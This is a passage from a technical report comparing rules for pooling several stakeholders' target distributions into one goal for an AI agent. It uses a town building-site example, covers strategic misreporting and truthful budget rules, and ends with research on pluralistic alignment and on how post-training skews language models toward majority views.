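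A target states what a stakeholder wants, so later outcomes cannot show that it was right or wrong. If the agent builds the library, stakeholder 1's target was not mistaken, because she never predicted a sports ground. Scoring the targets anyway would create a feedback loop, because the agent would treat its own choice as evidence that the person it favoured deserved more say. Suppose the agent follows the linear pool and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as if the targets were forecasts. After a single library, stakeholder 2's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02), or 0.976. The next site will then probably be a library too, which raises his weight further.

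The council could instead ask people after a few years whether they like the result and compare their answers with their original targets. This would measure how well each person predicts her own satisfaction. A resident who enjoys the library more than she expected might want to revise her target, but her mistake is no reason to give her less influence over the next site.

Some methods choose weights from the distributions alone. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) reviews one that maximises the pool's entropy, for use when nobody knows which experts are reliable. Applied to goals, this method would favour people who don't care. A completely indifferent resident who joined the two stakeholders would get all the weight, because her uniform target has the highest possible entropy.

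Another method in their review picks the weights that minimise the total forward KL divergence from the individual distributions to the logarithmic pool. It suits goals better because it partly corrects for sharpness. When stakeholder 1 squares her target, the method lowers her weight from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the library gets 0.246 instead of 0.086. But it would also lower the weight of a resident whose sharp target honestly showed that she cared more. Carvalho and colleagues also say that the choice to add up these particular divergences is ultimately arbitrary. Their own approach puts a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with data, so it needs evidence about who is right.

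### Heads, copies and who decides

Equal weights per head are the obvious starting point, but under the logarithmic pool they give equal influence only if the temperatures are comparable. They also require deciding what counts as a head, since the town's two stakeholders could be two people or two associations with very different numbers of members.

Suppose stakeholder 1's association splits in two and both halves submit her original target. If each of the three registered stakeholders has a weight of one third, the library's probability drops from 0.41 to 0.28 under the linear pool and from 0.292 to 0.142 under the logarithmic pool. Under the product of experts, it drops from 0.248 to 0.017, because the product gives every new entry an exponent of one.

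The designer can prevent this by making copies share the weight of the original. If each half of the split stakeholder has a weight of one quarter and stakeholder 2 has one half, the linear and logarithmic pools are exactly what they were before the split. Lee and colleagues rely on cloning invariance to let the members of a group be groups themselves. However, a copy has the same target distribution as a second person who sincerely wants the same thing, so the designer can't distinguish them from the distributions alone. The designer needs a reliable register of people, because another resident should add her own weight but the same resident under another name should not.

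Someone also has to decide who is on the register and whether everyone on it counts equally. Residents beside the site will live with the noise, and people from the next village may use the library. Pooling the stakeholders' own proposals for the weights would not settle this, since that pool would need weights too. In practice, an existing authority such as the elected council has to choose the initial register and weights, and residents can then challenge that decision through the same channels as any other.

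If nobody chooses the weights, the structure of the system determines them. In Vojnović's networks, suppose each of the other agents gives a central agent twice as much attention as the central agent gives all of them combined. The central agent then has two thirds of the influence, however many others there are. An error or deliberate distortion in that agent's rewards affects everyone.

### What people gain by exaggerating

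So far, this report has assumed that the stakeholders report their true targets. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most research on training AI systems with feedback from people who disagree makes the same assumption, although combining conflicting preferences gives people a reason to misreport them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) considers people who, like the stakeholders, report probability distributions, and who may distort them to pull the pooled result towards their own preferences.

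Under the linear pool, exaggeration pays whatever the others do, provided that the numbers express strength of preference. Stakeholder 1's report affects her average reward only through the term

w_1 Σ p_1′(x) r_1(x)

where p_1′ is the target she reports. This is largest when she puts all the probability on her favourite. If she reports (1, 0, 0) while stakeholder 2 is honest, the pool becomes (0.51, 0.40, 0.09) and her average reward rises from 1.91 to 2.08. If both of them do this, the pool is a coin toss between the sports ground and the library, and each gets 1.84. Both would have been better off if both had been honest, but neither can gain by being honest alone.

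Under the frequency reading, stakeholders have less incentive to misreport. Stakeholder 1 wants the pool to be close to (0.80, 0.02, 0.18). If she measures closeness by reverse KL, her best report is about (0.96, 0, 0.04), which reduces her divergence only from 0.96 to 0.90. The cap on her influence protects the other stakeholders by limiting how far her report can move the pool.

The logarithmic pool has no such cap. If stakeholder 1 knows stakeholder 2's report, she can make the pool equal any distribution that has no zeros. To get her own target p_1 with equal weights, she reports a distribution proportional to p_1(x)²/p_2(x), which is about (0.9944, 0.00002, 0.0056). Multiplying this by p_2, taking square roots and normalizing gives p_1 exactly. If she can report zeros, she can also make the sports ground certain by reporting (1, 0, 0), which vetoes every other option.

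A floor under the reported probabilities limits both tactics. The table shows the sports ground's resulting probability if only stakeholder 1 puts as much probability on it as the floor allows, and the park's if both stakeholders do the same for their favourites. With honest reports, the sports ground has a probability of 0.292 and the park 0.416.

| Lowest probability anyone may report | Sports ground if stakeholder 1 exaggerates | Park if both exaggerate |
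|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.515 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.772 | 0.016 |
| One in a million | 0.991 | 0.0005 |
| Zero | 1 | No pool exists |

Even the highest floor in the table leaves stakeholders with a strong incentive to exaggerate. Under the strength-of-preference reading, if stakeholder 1 alone exaggerates, her average reward rises from 1.99 to 2.24 and stakeholder 2's falls to 1.56. If both exaggerate, each gets 1.86, and the compromise that made multiplication attractive almost disappears. A higher floor would reduce the incentive, but it would also weaken honest objections.

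In larger groups, the product of experts is much more exposed to strategic reporting than the logarithmic pool. In the town of twenty residents, with ten of each type, the product gives the park 99.8 per cent. If reported probabilities have a floor of one in a million, a single resident who puts everything on the sports ground can raise its share to 99.5 per cent. Under the logarithmic pool, her report has a twentieth of the weight, and she raises the share from 29 to 42 per cent.

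*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that people may manipulate less if they don't know how others have voted or which rule will combine the votes, but adds that a designer often can't guarantee such ignorance. Under the linear pool, stakeholder 1 wouldn't need to know stakeholder 2's report, because exaggerating in favour of the sports ground helps her whatever that report is.

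### Truthful rules for dividing a budget

The closest worked-out theory of honest reporting is about public budgets. Each voter reports how she would divide the money among several projects, and a rule combines the reports into one division. Mathematically, each report is a target distribution. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) calls the plain average the natural rule but notes that voters can manipulate it.

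A median is harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose three people want a park to get 20, 40 and 60 per cent of a budget. The average is 40, and the third person can raise it to about 53 by asking for 100 per cent. The median is also 40, and it stays there if she does this. But if the group takes a separate median for each project, the medians may not add up to the whole budget.

Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan solved this with "moving phantoms". *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. With n voters, the rule adds n + 1 artificial votes, called phantoms, to the real votes on each project and takes the median. The phantoms start at zero and rise until the medians for all the projects sum to one. In the Independent Markets version, the phantoms rise at different, evenly spaced speeds.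 With two voters, they stand at t, t/2 and 0, where t is the position of the fastest phantom.

The five votes for the sports ground are therefore 0, 0.02, t/2, 0.80 and t. The votes for the library are the same, and those for the park are 0, 0.18, 0.18, t/2 and t. At t = 0.82, the medians are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, which sum to one, so Independent Markets gives the same result as the linear pool when the stakeholders are honest. If stakeholder 1 instead reports (1, 0, 0), the medians don't change, but the average moves to (0.51, 0.40, 0.09).

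Freeman and his co-authors proved that every moving-phantom rule is truthful, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting. The proof assumes that a voter's satisfaction is the overlap between her ideal budget p_i and the actual budget a:

Σ min(p_i(x), a(x))

The overlap between two budgets is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Stakeholder 1's budget has an overlap of 0.61 with (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), and stakeholder 1 cannot increase it by reporting a different budget.

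Under the same rule, a stakeholder who cares about something other than overlap can gain by misreporting. If stakeholder 1 reports (0.5, 0, 0.5), all three medians become one third. Her overlap falls to 0.53, so she would not misreport this way if she cared about overlap. But if her numbers express strength of preference, her average reward rises from 1.91 to 1.96. If she measures dissatisfaction by reverse KL, her dissatisfaction falls from 0.96 to 0.85. The guarantee therefore does not cover people who judge the agent by reverse KL, the divergence that most agents minimise.

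Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, question whether overlap describes what people want, even from budgets. Overlap implies that someone whose ideal division between three countries is (10%, 40%, 50%) would be quite satisfied with (0%, 45%, 55%), although one country gets nothing. They propose dividing each project's actual share by the voter's ideal share, a(x)/p_i(x), and measuring her satisfaction by the smallest ratio among the projects she wants to fund. Her satisfaction is then zero if any of them gets nothing. Independent Markets is no longer truthful under this measure. In their example, two voters have ideal budgets (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), and the rule returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the first voter reports (0.82, 0.18, 0), it returns (0.62, 0.18, 0.2), and her smallest ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

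For voters with these preferences, Brandt and colleagues show that the best rule maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction. Under this rule, even voters who coordinate their reports cannot manipulate the result to their joint advantage. In the town, the rule gives (0.449, 0.449, 0.101). The park gets less than the 0.18 both stakeholders asked for because each of them is furthest from getting enough of her favourite, and the rule shrinks everything else to compensate. The logarithmic pool is also a product rule, but it raises the park's share.

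When overlap is the right measure and there are more than two projects, a truthful rule must also give up either proportionality or efficiency, as Brandt and colleagues prove. A rule is proportional if, when each voter wants all the money to go to a single project, each project's share of the money equals its share of the voters. It is efficient if no other budget would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. A truthful rule that maximises total overlap is efficient but not proportional. If 51 of 100 voters want only a sports ground and 49 want only a library, it gives the sports ground everything, while Independent Markets divides the money 51 to 49.

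Cembrano and colleagues measure how much total overlap a proportional rule must lose. Their new rule, UtilProp, is truthful and proportional, and in every case it gives at least as much total overlap as any other proportional moving-phantom rule. With three projects, the best possible budget can have up to 1.37 times the total overlap of UtilProp's budget, and no proportional rule has a better worst case. They also consider a stronger form of fairness, in which the final budget splits into equal personal shares and each voter's share goes only to projects that have not received more than she wanted. No truthful rule that treats all projects alike can guarantee this.

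These rules suit the frequency reading best, where both the target and the result are sets of shares. For a single building, Brandt and colleagues point out that people typically prefer one option for certain to any mixture, so a mixed target is not their ideal outcome. Allowing for every kind of preference doesn't solve the problem. Brandt and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhou that covers all continuous and convex preferences, where convex means roughly that a blend of two budgets is never worse than both. If there are at least three projects and the rule can reach a full range of budgets, a dictatorship is the only rule under which no one can gain by misreporting. A designer who wants honest reports therefore has to know something about how people judge results before choosing a rule.

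## Mixed rules from control theory

Early on, control theorists faced the problem of merging goals, because fully probabilistic design gives every decision maker an "ideal" distribution over how the whole system should behave. When several decision makers share one system, their ideals can conflict, as stakeholders' targets do. Some of the resulting merging rules average in some places and multiply in others.

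### Choosing a compromise by minimising divergence

Kárný and Guy treat the choice of a compromise as one more decision problem and solve it by minimising a KL divergence. They start with a prior, here a probability distribution over all the possible compromises f. Each participant i has a limit on the expected forward KL, KL(p_i||f). Among the distributions over compromises that respect every limit, Kárný and Guy choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the prior. It is proportional to

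prior(f) × exp[−Σ λ_i KL(p_i||f)]

The limits determine the weights λ_i, as they did for the image-generating models, and a limit that would hold anyway gives a weight of zero. Expanding the divergence shows that participant i multiplies the prior by f(x) to the power λ_i p_i(x) for each outcome x. If the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, these powers simply add to its parameters ν(x). The average compromise is then

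[ν(x) + Σ λ_i p_i(x)] / [Σ ν(x) + Σ λ_i]

This is a linear pool in which the prior counts as one more target. In the town, with a prior that treats all compromises as equally likely and a limit of 0.60 for each stakeholder, the park gets a probability of 0.23, between the linear pool's 0.18 and the prior's one third. The two limits cannot both be below 0.47, the lowest average forward KL that any plan can achieve. If both are above about 0.94, neither limit has any effect, and the agent gives all three buildings equal chances. Limits also give stakeholders a new way to exaggerate, since claiming to tolerate less gets them more weight.

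Kárný and Guy also let a participant state only part of an ideal, and they fill in the rest from the merged distribution. This helps the two residents who care about different features of the library, the first about early closing and the second about brick. If the prior has negligible weight, the merged probability x of early closing is the average of the first resident's 0.9 and the second resident's filled-in value, which is x. Therefore x = 0.9, and the same holds for brick. Both residents get what they asked for, whereas a linear pool that treated a missing preference as a wish for equal chances would give each feature a probability of 0.7.

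This kind of merging removes individual vetoes, as any linear pool does, although *On dynamic decision making scenarios with multiple participants* notes that a zero in a single participant's ideal acts as a hard constraint on actions.

### Who merges, and what they merge

Most of this literature is about merging knowledge. Kárný and Guy present their formula for knowledge first and then extend it to preferences. *Merging of fragmental probabilistic information for a flatly structured cooperation* also recommends its method for working out both aims and models. In *Cooperation via sharing of probabilistic information* (Kárný, Guy and colleagues, 2009), participants give a few neighbours the distributions they use for their decisions, which in this framework include their ideals. But *Towards Estimation-Based Merging of Knowledge* (Kárný, Bodini and Ruggeri, 2007) combines only the neighbours'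 models of the environment.

These schemes have no central authority. Kárný (2017), in *Implementable Prescriptive Decision Making*, assumes self-interested participants who have no facilitator and won't spend much effort on merging. Kracík (2008), in *On Bayesian Decision Making with Multiple Participants*, found that the general problem is much deeper than it first appears, but that some practically important cases need no new method, only a detailed model of each participant's knowledge and preferences.

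Shahram Azizi and Anthony Quinn instead proposed a central "deliberator", to whom the participants send their predictions of the same quantity. The deliberator has a model of that quantity with unknown parameters, and limits the expected forward KL from each participant's prediction to the model. Among the distributions over parameters that meet these limits, it chooses the one closest to a prior, as in Kárný and Guy's method. When the parameters are the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, the result is again a linear pool that includes the prior.

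This scheme merges knowledge, and if it were used for goals, the result would depend heavily on the deliberator's choice of model. In the footpath example, if the model is a single bell curve of variance 1, its most likely centre is again the oak, given equal weights and no prior preference. A model with a separate probability for each possible position would keep the two peaks on either side of the oak.

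Azizi and Quinn's approach can also set weights without asking anyone, by giving more weight to participants whose distributions are close to the others'. This makes sense for forecasts, since an unusual one may well be a mistake, but an unusual wish is not a mistake. If two residents share stakeholder 1's target and a third has stakeholder 2's, this method would cut the third resident's weight from a third to a fifth.

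### Multiplying within regions and adding between them

Kárný (2026), in *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, tries to narrow the wide choice of rules that Koliander and colleagues surveyed. He uses principles of fully probabilistic design to derive a hybrid rule for combining knowledge.

The designer first divides the outcomes into non-overlapping regions. Kárný suggests grouping outcomes by which of the distributions are positive on them, so one region might contain the outcomes that everybody considers possible and another those that only one person does. The designer also supplies a prior q0 that is positive everywhere.

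Within each region c, the rule takes the distributions that cover the region, rescales each to sum to one there, and forms their normalised weighted geometric average, r_c. The prior can also be included, with its own weight. The rule chooses weights that sum to one and minimise the average's normalising sum. With these weights, r_c has the same reverse KL from every distribution with a positive weight, and no larger a reverse KL from any other. It therefore minimises the largest of these divergences, whereas a logarithmic pool with fixed weights minimises their weighted average.

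The last step joins the regions by a weighted sum, Σ b_c r_c(x). The result's divergence from the prior has two parts, one for how much probability each region gets and one for how that probability is spread inside it. Minimising the total over the weights b_c gives

b_c ∝ q0(c) exp[−KL(r_c||q0,c)]

where q0(c) is the prior probability of the region and q0,c is the prior rescaled within it. A region thus loses weight when its pooled distribution differs from the prior. Kárný's derivation replaces the exact objective with an upper bound when it chooses the regional pools, so the rule is only approximately optimal.

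With a single region, the rule reduces to a geometric pool with optimised exponents, which Kárný had covered in a 2025 article on information fusion. If the distributions do not overlap and each region has only one of them, the rule reduces to a linear pool with weights b_c.

Kárný's numerical example has two densities on a line, one constant and one sloping, which overlap only in the middle. He compares such cases to echo chambers with little in common. The optimised exponents in the middle region are 0.53 and 0.47. That region gets 68 per cent of the probability, and the outer two get 11 and 21 per cent. An ordinary geometric pool would put all the probability in the middle, because one of the two densities is zero in each outer region. The paper has no other test. Kárný argues that a deduced result needs no simulations to verify it, which may be true of the mathematics, but the deduction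 starts from assumptions about knowledge.

### Using the regional rule for wishes

When applied to goals, the rule seems to compromise where people's wishes overlap and give each person a share where they do not. Suppose the site could also become a skate park or a theatre. Stakeholder 1 gives the skate park 0.5 and the theatre zero, stakeholder 2 does the reverse, and each divides the other 0.5 among the original buildings in the same proportions as before. The options then form three regions: the skate park, the theatre, and the three buildings that both stakeholders accept. The table uses a uniform prior.

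| | Skate park | Theatre | Sports ground | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
| Kárný's rule | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.248 |
| Regional rule with averaged shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.208 |

Kárný's rule favours the park among the shared options and still gives some probability to each building that only one stakeholder wants. However, the skate park's probability of 0.202 comes almost entirely from the prior. If stakeholder 1 raised her probability for the skate park from 0.5 to 0.9 and scaled down the rest of her target, the linear pool would give it 0.45, but Kárný's rule would still give it 0.202, because rescaling within regions discards the total that each person gave to a region. A designer could fix this by giving each region the average of the stakeholders'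 totals, as in the last row. The repaired rule would suit a town that wants fixed shares for different kinds of use and a compromise within each kind.

The treatment of zeros is harder to repair. When experts pool their knowledge, a zero can mean that one expert's model doesn't cover part of the range, and it makes sense to rely there on the experts whose models do. But a stakeholder's zero may mean that they reject the outcome. Stakeholder 2 gave the skate park zero, yet Kárný's rule gives it a 20 per cent chance. If he had given it one in a million instead, both stakeholders would have covered it, so the rule would have multiplied their probabilities and cut its chance to below 1 per cent. He could therefore almost block the skate park by pretending to want it slightly.

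The optimised exponents partly correct for exaggeration. When stakeholder 1 squares her original target, her exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.43, and the library gets 0.15 instead of 0.086. But the goal that minimises the largest divergence does not depend on how many people hold each view. If 999 residents had stakeholder 1's target and one had stakeholder 2's, the town would get the same goal as if there were one of each. Ignoring duplicates is sensible when they repeat the same information, and it removes any gain from registering twice, but few towns would accept it when the duplicates are different residents who share a view.

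Someone must also choose the regions. The original three-building targets contain no zeros, so they form a single region, and the rule returns the logarithmic pool, which gives the park 0.416. If the designer put the park in its own region, each building would get one third under a uniform prior. Kárný says one could optimise the regions too, though he calls this hard, and the choice would still depend on the prior.

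### Power means

A simpler way to get something between the two averages is to use a power mean:

p(x) ∝ [Σ w_i p_i(x)^r]^(1/r)

Setting r = 1 gives the linear pool, and letting r approach zero gives the logarithmic pool. In the town, r = 1/2 gives (0.374, 0.374, 0.251). A designer can also choose a negative r. *On pooling‐based track fusion strategies* applies the harmonic mean, r = −1, to combining data from several sensors. This rule would give the park 0.70.

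Power means need no regions and no prior, but for exponents r between 0 and 1 they lack both the linear pool's consistency when outcomes merge and the logarithmic pool's consistency when an option disappears. For any r above zero, a stakeholder also can't rule out an option by giving it zero probability. If stakeholder 2 moves his 0.02 for the sports ground to the library, the sports ground's combined probability at r = 1/2 falls only from 0.374 to 0.306.

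### Borrowing behaviour without sharing goals

Mixing other people's distributions does not always mean adopting their goals. Russo (2020), in *On the crowdsourcing of behaviors for autonomous agents*, considers an agent that has its own target and its own reward but builds its behaviour out of behaviours supplied by contributors. At each step, the agent chooses weights α_i to make

KL(Σ α_i π_i||p) − average reward

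as small as possible, where π_i is contributor i's behaviour and p is the agent's target. The contributors need not know what the agent is trying to do, and the agent has no duty to satisfy them. A contributor whose behaviour doesn't help simply gets no weight.

Russo replaces the divergence of the mixture with the weighted average of the contributors' separate divergences, which is never smaller than the original. This average is a weighted sum, so the best choice is to follow a single contributor at each step. In his example, a car travels through a network of six junctions and can draw on routes from two other cars. Its passengers prefer junctions 2, 4 and 5. The car goes through 2 and 4 when the reward favours junction 2 over junction 3, and through 3 and 5 when it favours junction 3. Garrabé and Russo (2021), in *On the design of autonomous agents from multiple data sources*, prove that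 this selection is exactly optimal if the agent must pick one source at a time.

An agent that may mix sources can sometimes match its target more closely than one that must select a single source. The town's two committees are contributors in Russo's sense. Under his approximation, an agent whose target is the logarithmic pool would choose the parks committee, leaving a divergence of 0.069. It would match the target exactly if it sent the decision to the parks committee with probability 0.63 and to the buildings committee otherwise. Russo justifies the approximation partly by a lemma that the exact problem is not convex, so a search could get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The lemma appears to be wrong for a single step, because KL(q||p) is convex in q and a mixture is linear in its weights. His other reason, that the divergence of a mixture can be difficult to compute when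 the outcomes are continuous, still holds.

Russo's method starts from an existing target, so it cannot determine whose wishes that target should reflect. The town would have to pool the stakeholders' targets first, then use the committees to pursue the pooled target. If the designer treated the committees' habits as wishes and averaged them, the park would get 0.35, which neither stakeholder helped choose.

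## What the choice means for AI systems serving people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reflect the differing values of the people they serve. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable system answers from a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Sorensen and colleagues mostly discuss language models, but they expect the definitions to apply to actions too.

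### How the three forms relate to pooling

Matching a population is linear pooling with population shares as weights. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the population's distribution over answers as

P(y) = Σ w_g P_g(y)

where P_g is the distribution of answers within group g and w_g is the group's share of the population. Each person must belong to exactly one group. If the council pooled "parents" and "tenants", for example, tenants with children would count twice.

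In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a system that computes this sum. They trained six small language models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. A larger model reads a comment from each small model and produces a distribution over answers for each comment. The system averages these distributions, using weights such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

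Survey respondents usually give a single answer, which contains less information than a target distribution. If 90 per cent of residents choose the sports ground and 10 per cent choose the library, the population's distribution is (0.90, 0.10, 0). The park gets zero, although it may be everybody's second choice. A system that matches such a survey is therefore closer to Gibbard's random dictatorship than to an average of whole targets. The logarithmic pool could not use these answers, because every option gets a zero from somebody.

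A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups that choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the groups still matches the population exactly. An agent that mixed up the town's two stakeholders would likewise compute the right equally weighted pool. The mistake would do no harm on the shared site, but each stakeholder would get the other's answer if they asked for separate advice.

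Steering avoids pooling because the system follows one perspective at a time. In Feng and colleagues' version, the larger model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and ignores the other comments. Someone still has to decide which perspectives the system will adopt. Sorensen and colleagues suggest refusing some, such as hate speech. They also warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

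Neither average ensures that a system presents the range of reasonable answers. The linear pool gives some probability to every answer that anyone wants, including unreasonable ones, but a system that samples from it once shows only one answer. The logarithmic pool can lose a reasonable answer because one person gave it zero probability. It also favours compromises, which don't show the range of views. For example, recommending the park doesn't explain why some residents want a library. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a related finding by Poole-Dayan and others that covering more viewpoints is associated with somewhat less political neutrality.

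For this form of pluralism, the larger model in Feng and colleagues' system reads all six comments and summarises them in one response, without combining probabilities. The researchers tested the system on situations for which a dataset lists the relevant values. With ChatGPT as the larger model, responses reflected only 29 per cent of the listed values, compared with 19 per cent for the best alternative method.

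### A minority of one in ten

The choice of pooling rule has different effects when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 90 per cent of the town's residents have stakeholder 1's target, 10 per cent have stakeholder 2's, and the weights match these shares.

| | Sports ground | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.722 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.726 | 0.038 | 0.236 |

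The majority's favourite has almost the same probability under both rules. The logarithmic pool lowers the probability of the library, the minority's favourite, by six percentage points, and nearly all of that goes to the park, the shared second choice.

The minority does worse here under the logarithmic pool than under the linear pool, even though the logarithmic pool favours common ground. On the reward scale used earlier, each person's favourite is worth 3.69, the park 2.20 and the least favourite building 0. Moving from the linear to the logarithmic pool lowers the minority's average reward from 0.76 to 0.66 and raises the majority's from 3.06 to 3.20. The minority gets more of its second choice, but this replaces its first choice rather than its last. With these targets, the minority does better under the logarithmic pool only if it has at least about 43 per cent of the weight.

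The difference comes from the majority's dislike of the library. In the linear pool, that dislike cannot reduce the minority's contribution of 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08. The logarithmic pool multiplies the majority's 0.02 by the minority's 0.80, with the majority's probability weighted nine times as heavily. The sports ground is then 19 times as likely as the library, compared with about 7 times under the linear pool.

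The minority does even worse under the product of experts. With nine residents of the first type and one of the second, this method gives the sports ground a probability of more than 99.99 per cent, so the minority has almost no chance of getting either the library or the park.

### Many separate answers

The linear pool has the stronger case when a system answers many people separately and one person's answer doesn't bind anyone else. Over a thousand recommendations, it would suggest the library about 98 times, compared with 38 for the logarithmic pool. The linear pool thus keeps a minority's view visible roughly in proportion to its size. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that language models that nearly always give the majority's answer will reinforce dominant narratives as more people rely on them for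 information.

Critics can reply that each user sees only one sampled answer. A resident from the minority who asks for a recommendation would hear "sports ground" about seven times in ten and "library" only once in ten. If the system knows what she values, or can ask her, steering its answer toward those values serves her better without making the other residents worse off. A system that answers proportionally also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the system to reasonable answers. They also treat questions with verifiable answers separately, because a system shouldn't state a falsehood a tenth of the time just because a tenth of the population believes it.

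The system could also offer several answers and let the user choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) compare a model that gives k responses to each question with any model that gives one. The first model wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its k responses at least as much as the other model's response. They prove that independent samples from a suitably trained model can guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1), and that no method can guarantee more. The guaranteed win rate is about 67 per cent with two responses and 90 per cent with nine.

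Cai and Zheng also show why training for majority approval wastes the extra responses. A model trained this way may learn to give only the response that most people prefer, so asking it again produces the same one. For one popular method, Nash learning from human feedback, they prove that in some cases no number of responses can raise the guarantee noticeably above one half.

However, their guarantee gives small minorities little protection. If a system never mentions the library, only the 10 per cent of people who want one would prefer a rival that recommends it. The system would still win 90 per cent of the time, so it could meet the guarantee with as many as nine responses. Sampling from a pool does not ensure that the library appears either. Five draws from the linear pool have a 40 per cent chance of including it, and five from the logarithmic pool have an 18 per cent chance. With only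 three buildings, the system should list them all.

### Whether language models can match a population

A system can follow a linear pool of answers only if it can reproduce the shares, and the usual training works against this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model then maximises the learned reward with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer one of two responses. Slocum and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of strength β, the best trained model gives that response a probability proportional to

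(starting probability) × p^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model is even-handed, β = 0.1 turns an 80/20 split into 99.9999 to 0.0001, and with a 90/10 split it gives the minority's answer a chance of about three in ten billion. A product of ten experts whose targets all equal the population's shares gives the same result.

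As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give the entropy part its own strength, α. The exponent on p then becomes 1/α, so α = 1 restores the population's shares, apart from the starting model's remaining influence. When they trained a model with seven billion parameters, results were best between the standard method and full proportionality. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the training data, and they suggest that some of this disagreement is noise, in which case favouring the majority helps. A designer who wants proportional answers therefore has to separate real differences in values from careless ratings.

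Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether training exaggerates a majority. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different most common answers, and wrote 25 versions of each training question. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100 per cent of the examples, in steps of 10. They trained three language models using five sequences of training methods. All five sequences made the models more one-sided than the data on questions covered in training. The models shifted in the same direction on new questions, but by less.

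Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared full distributions, so the models did depart from the shares in their training data. Part of the pattern could still come from scoring only the model's most likely answer, because a model that gave the two answers exactly 90 and 10 per cent would then look completely one-sided. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the shares in the training data.

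Their experiment also shows that an imbalance can be hard to undo. They started with eleven copies of one model, trained to favour the two parties to different degrees. More training on example answers brought every copy back to agreeing equally with both parties when each party supplied between 40 and 60 per cent of the examples. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, barely moved the copies when the data were balanced, and the most one-sided copies needed data that clearly favoured the opposing party.

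Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separate two tasks that earlier studies often mixed up. In one, a model answers repeatedly as a survey participant, and the researchers count its answers. In the other, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. They used 59 questions about economics from a 2019 American survey and compared three models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) from the real survey results. Zero is a perfect match, and giving every option the same probability scores 0.271.

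| Model | Sampled answers, before / after post-training | Stated percentages, before / after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 / 0.458 | 0.236 / 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.248 / 0.372 | 0.278 / 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.274 / 0.427 | 0.223 / 0.185 |

Post-training made the sampled answers much worse, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to encourage variety. It also led the models to exaggerate differences between demographic groups to about twice their real size, up from about 70 per cent before post-training. Post-training improved the stated percentages for two of the three models, and a larger commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the lowest error on these, at 0.142. Companies do not release the versions of their leading models from before post-training, so outsiders cannot check whether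 the pattern holds for those models.

These results suggest that a practical way to follow a linear pool is to have a post-trained model state the percentages and an ordinary random number generator make the draw. The model's errors are still large compared with the difference between the rules. The distance between the linear and logarithmic pools is only 0.06 in the 90/10 town and 0.24 with equal groups. Relying on a model's wrong guesses about what people want could therefore do more harm than choosing the wrong rule.

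Special training can reduce the errors. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) presents a method meant to make models produce a suitable spread of answers. It reports that standard instruction training made Gemma and Qwen models' probabilities less accurate in all ten comparisons, while this method gave the most accurate probabilities in nine of fifteen. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains models on how answers change from one group to another. On five survey datasets, this training did better than existing methods and needed up to 69 per cent less real data.

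All these studies pool answers or preferences between answers. In none of them did researchers collect people's target distributions over states of the world, give an agent the pooled result and observe what it brought about. A person who says in a survey that she favours a library has not said how often she wants libraries built, or how she would feel about a park. The studies do support the narrower conclusion that a designer cannot assume a model trained on a mixture of views will keep that mixture or impersonate a group accurately. An agent that uses such a model to represent stakeholders could start with the wrong targets, and further training could then sharpen the goal beyond what the pooling rule specifies. The experiments don't test whether the stakeholders would be satisfied with the outcome.

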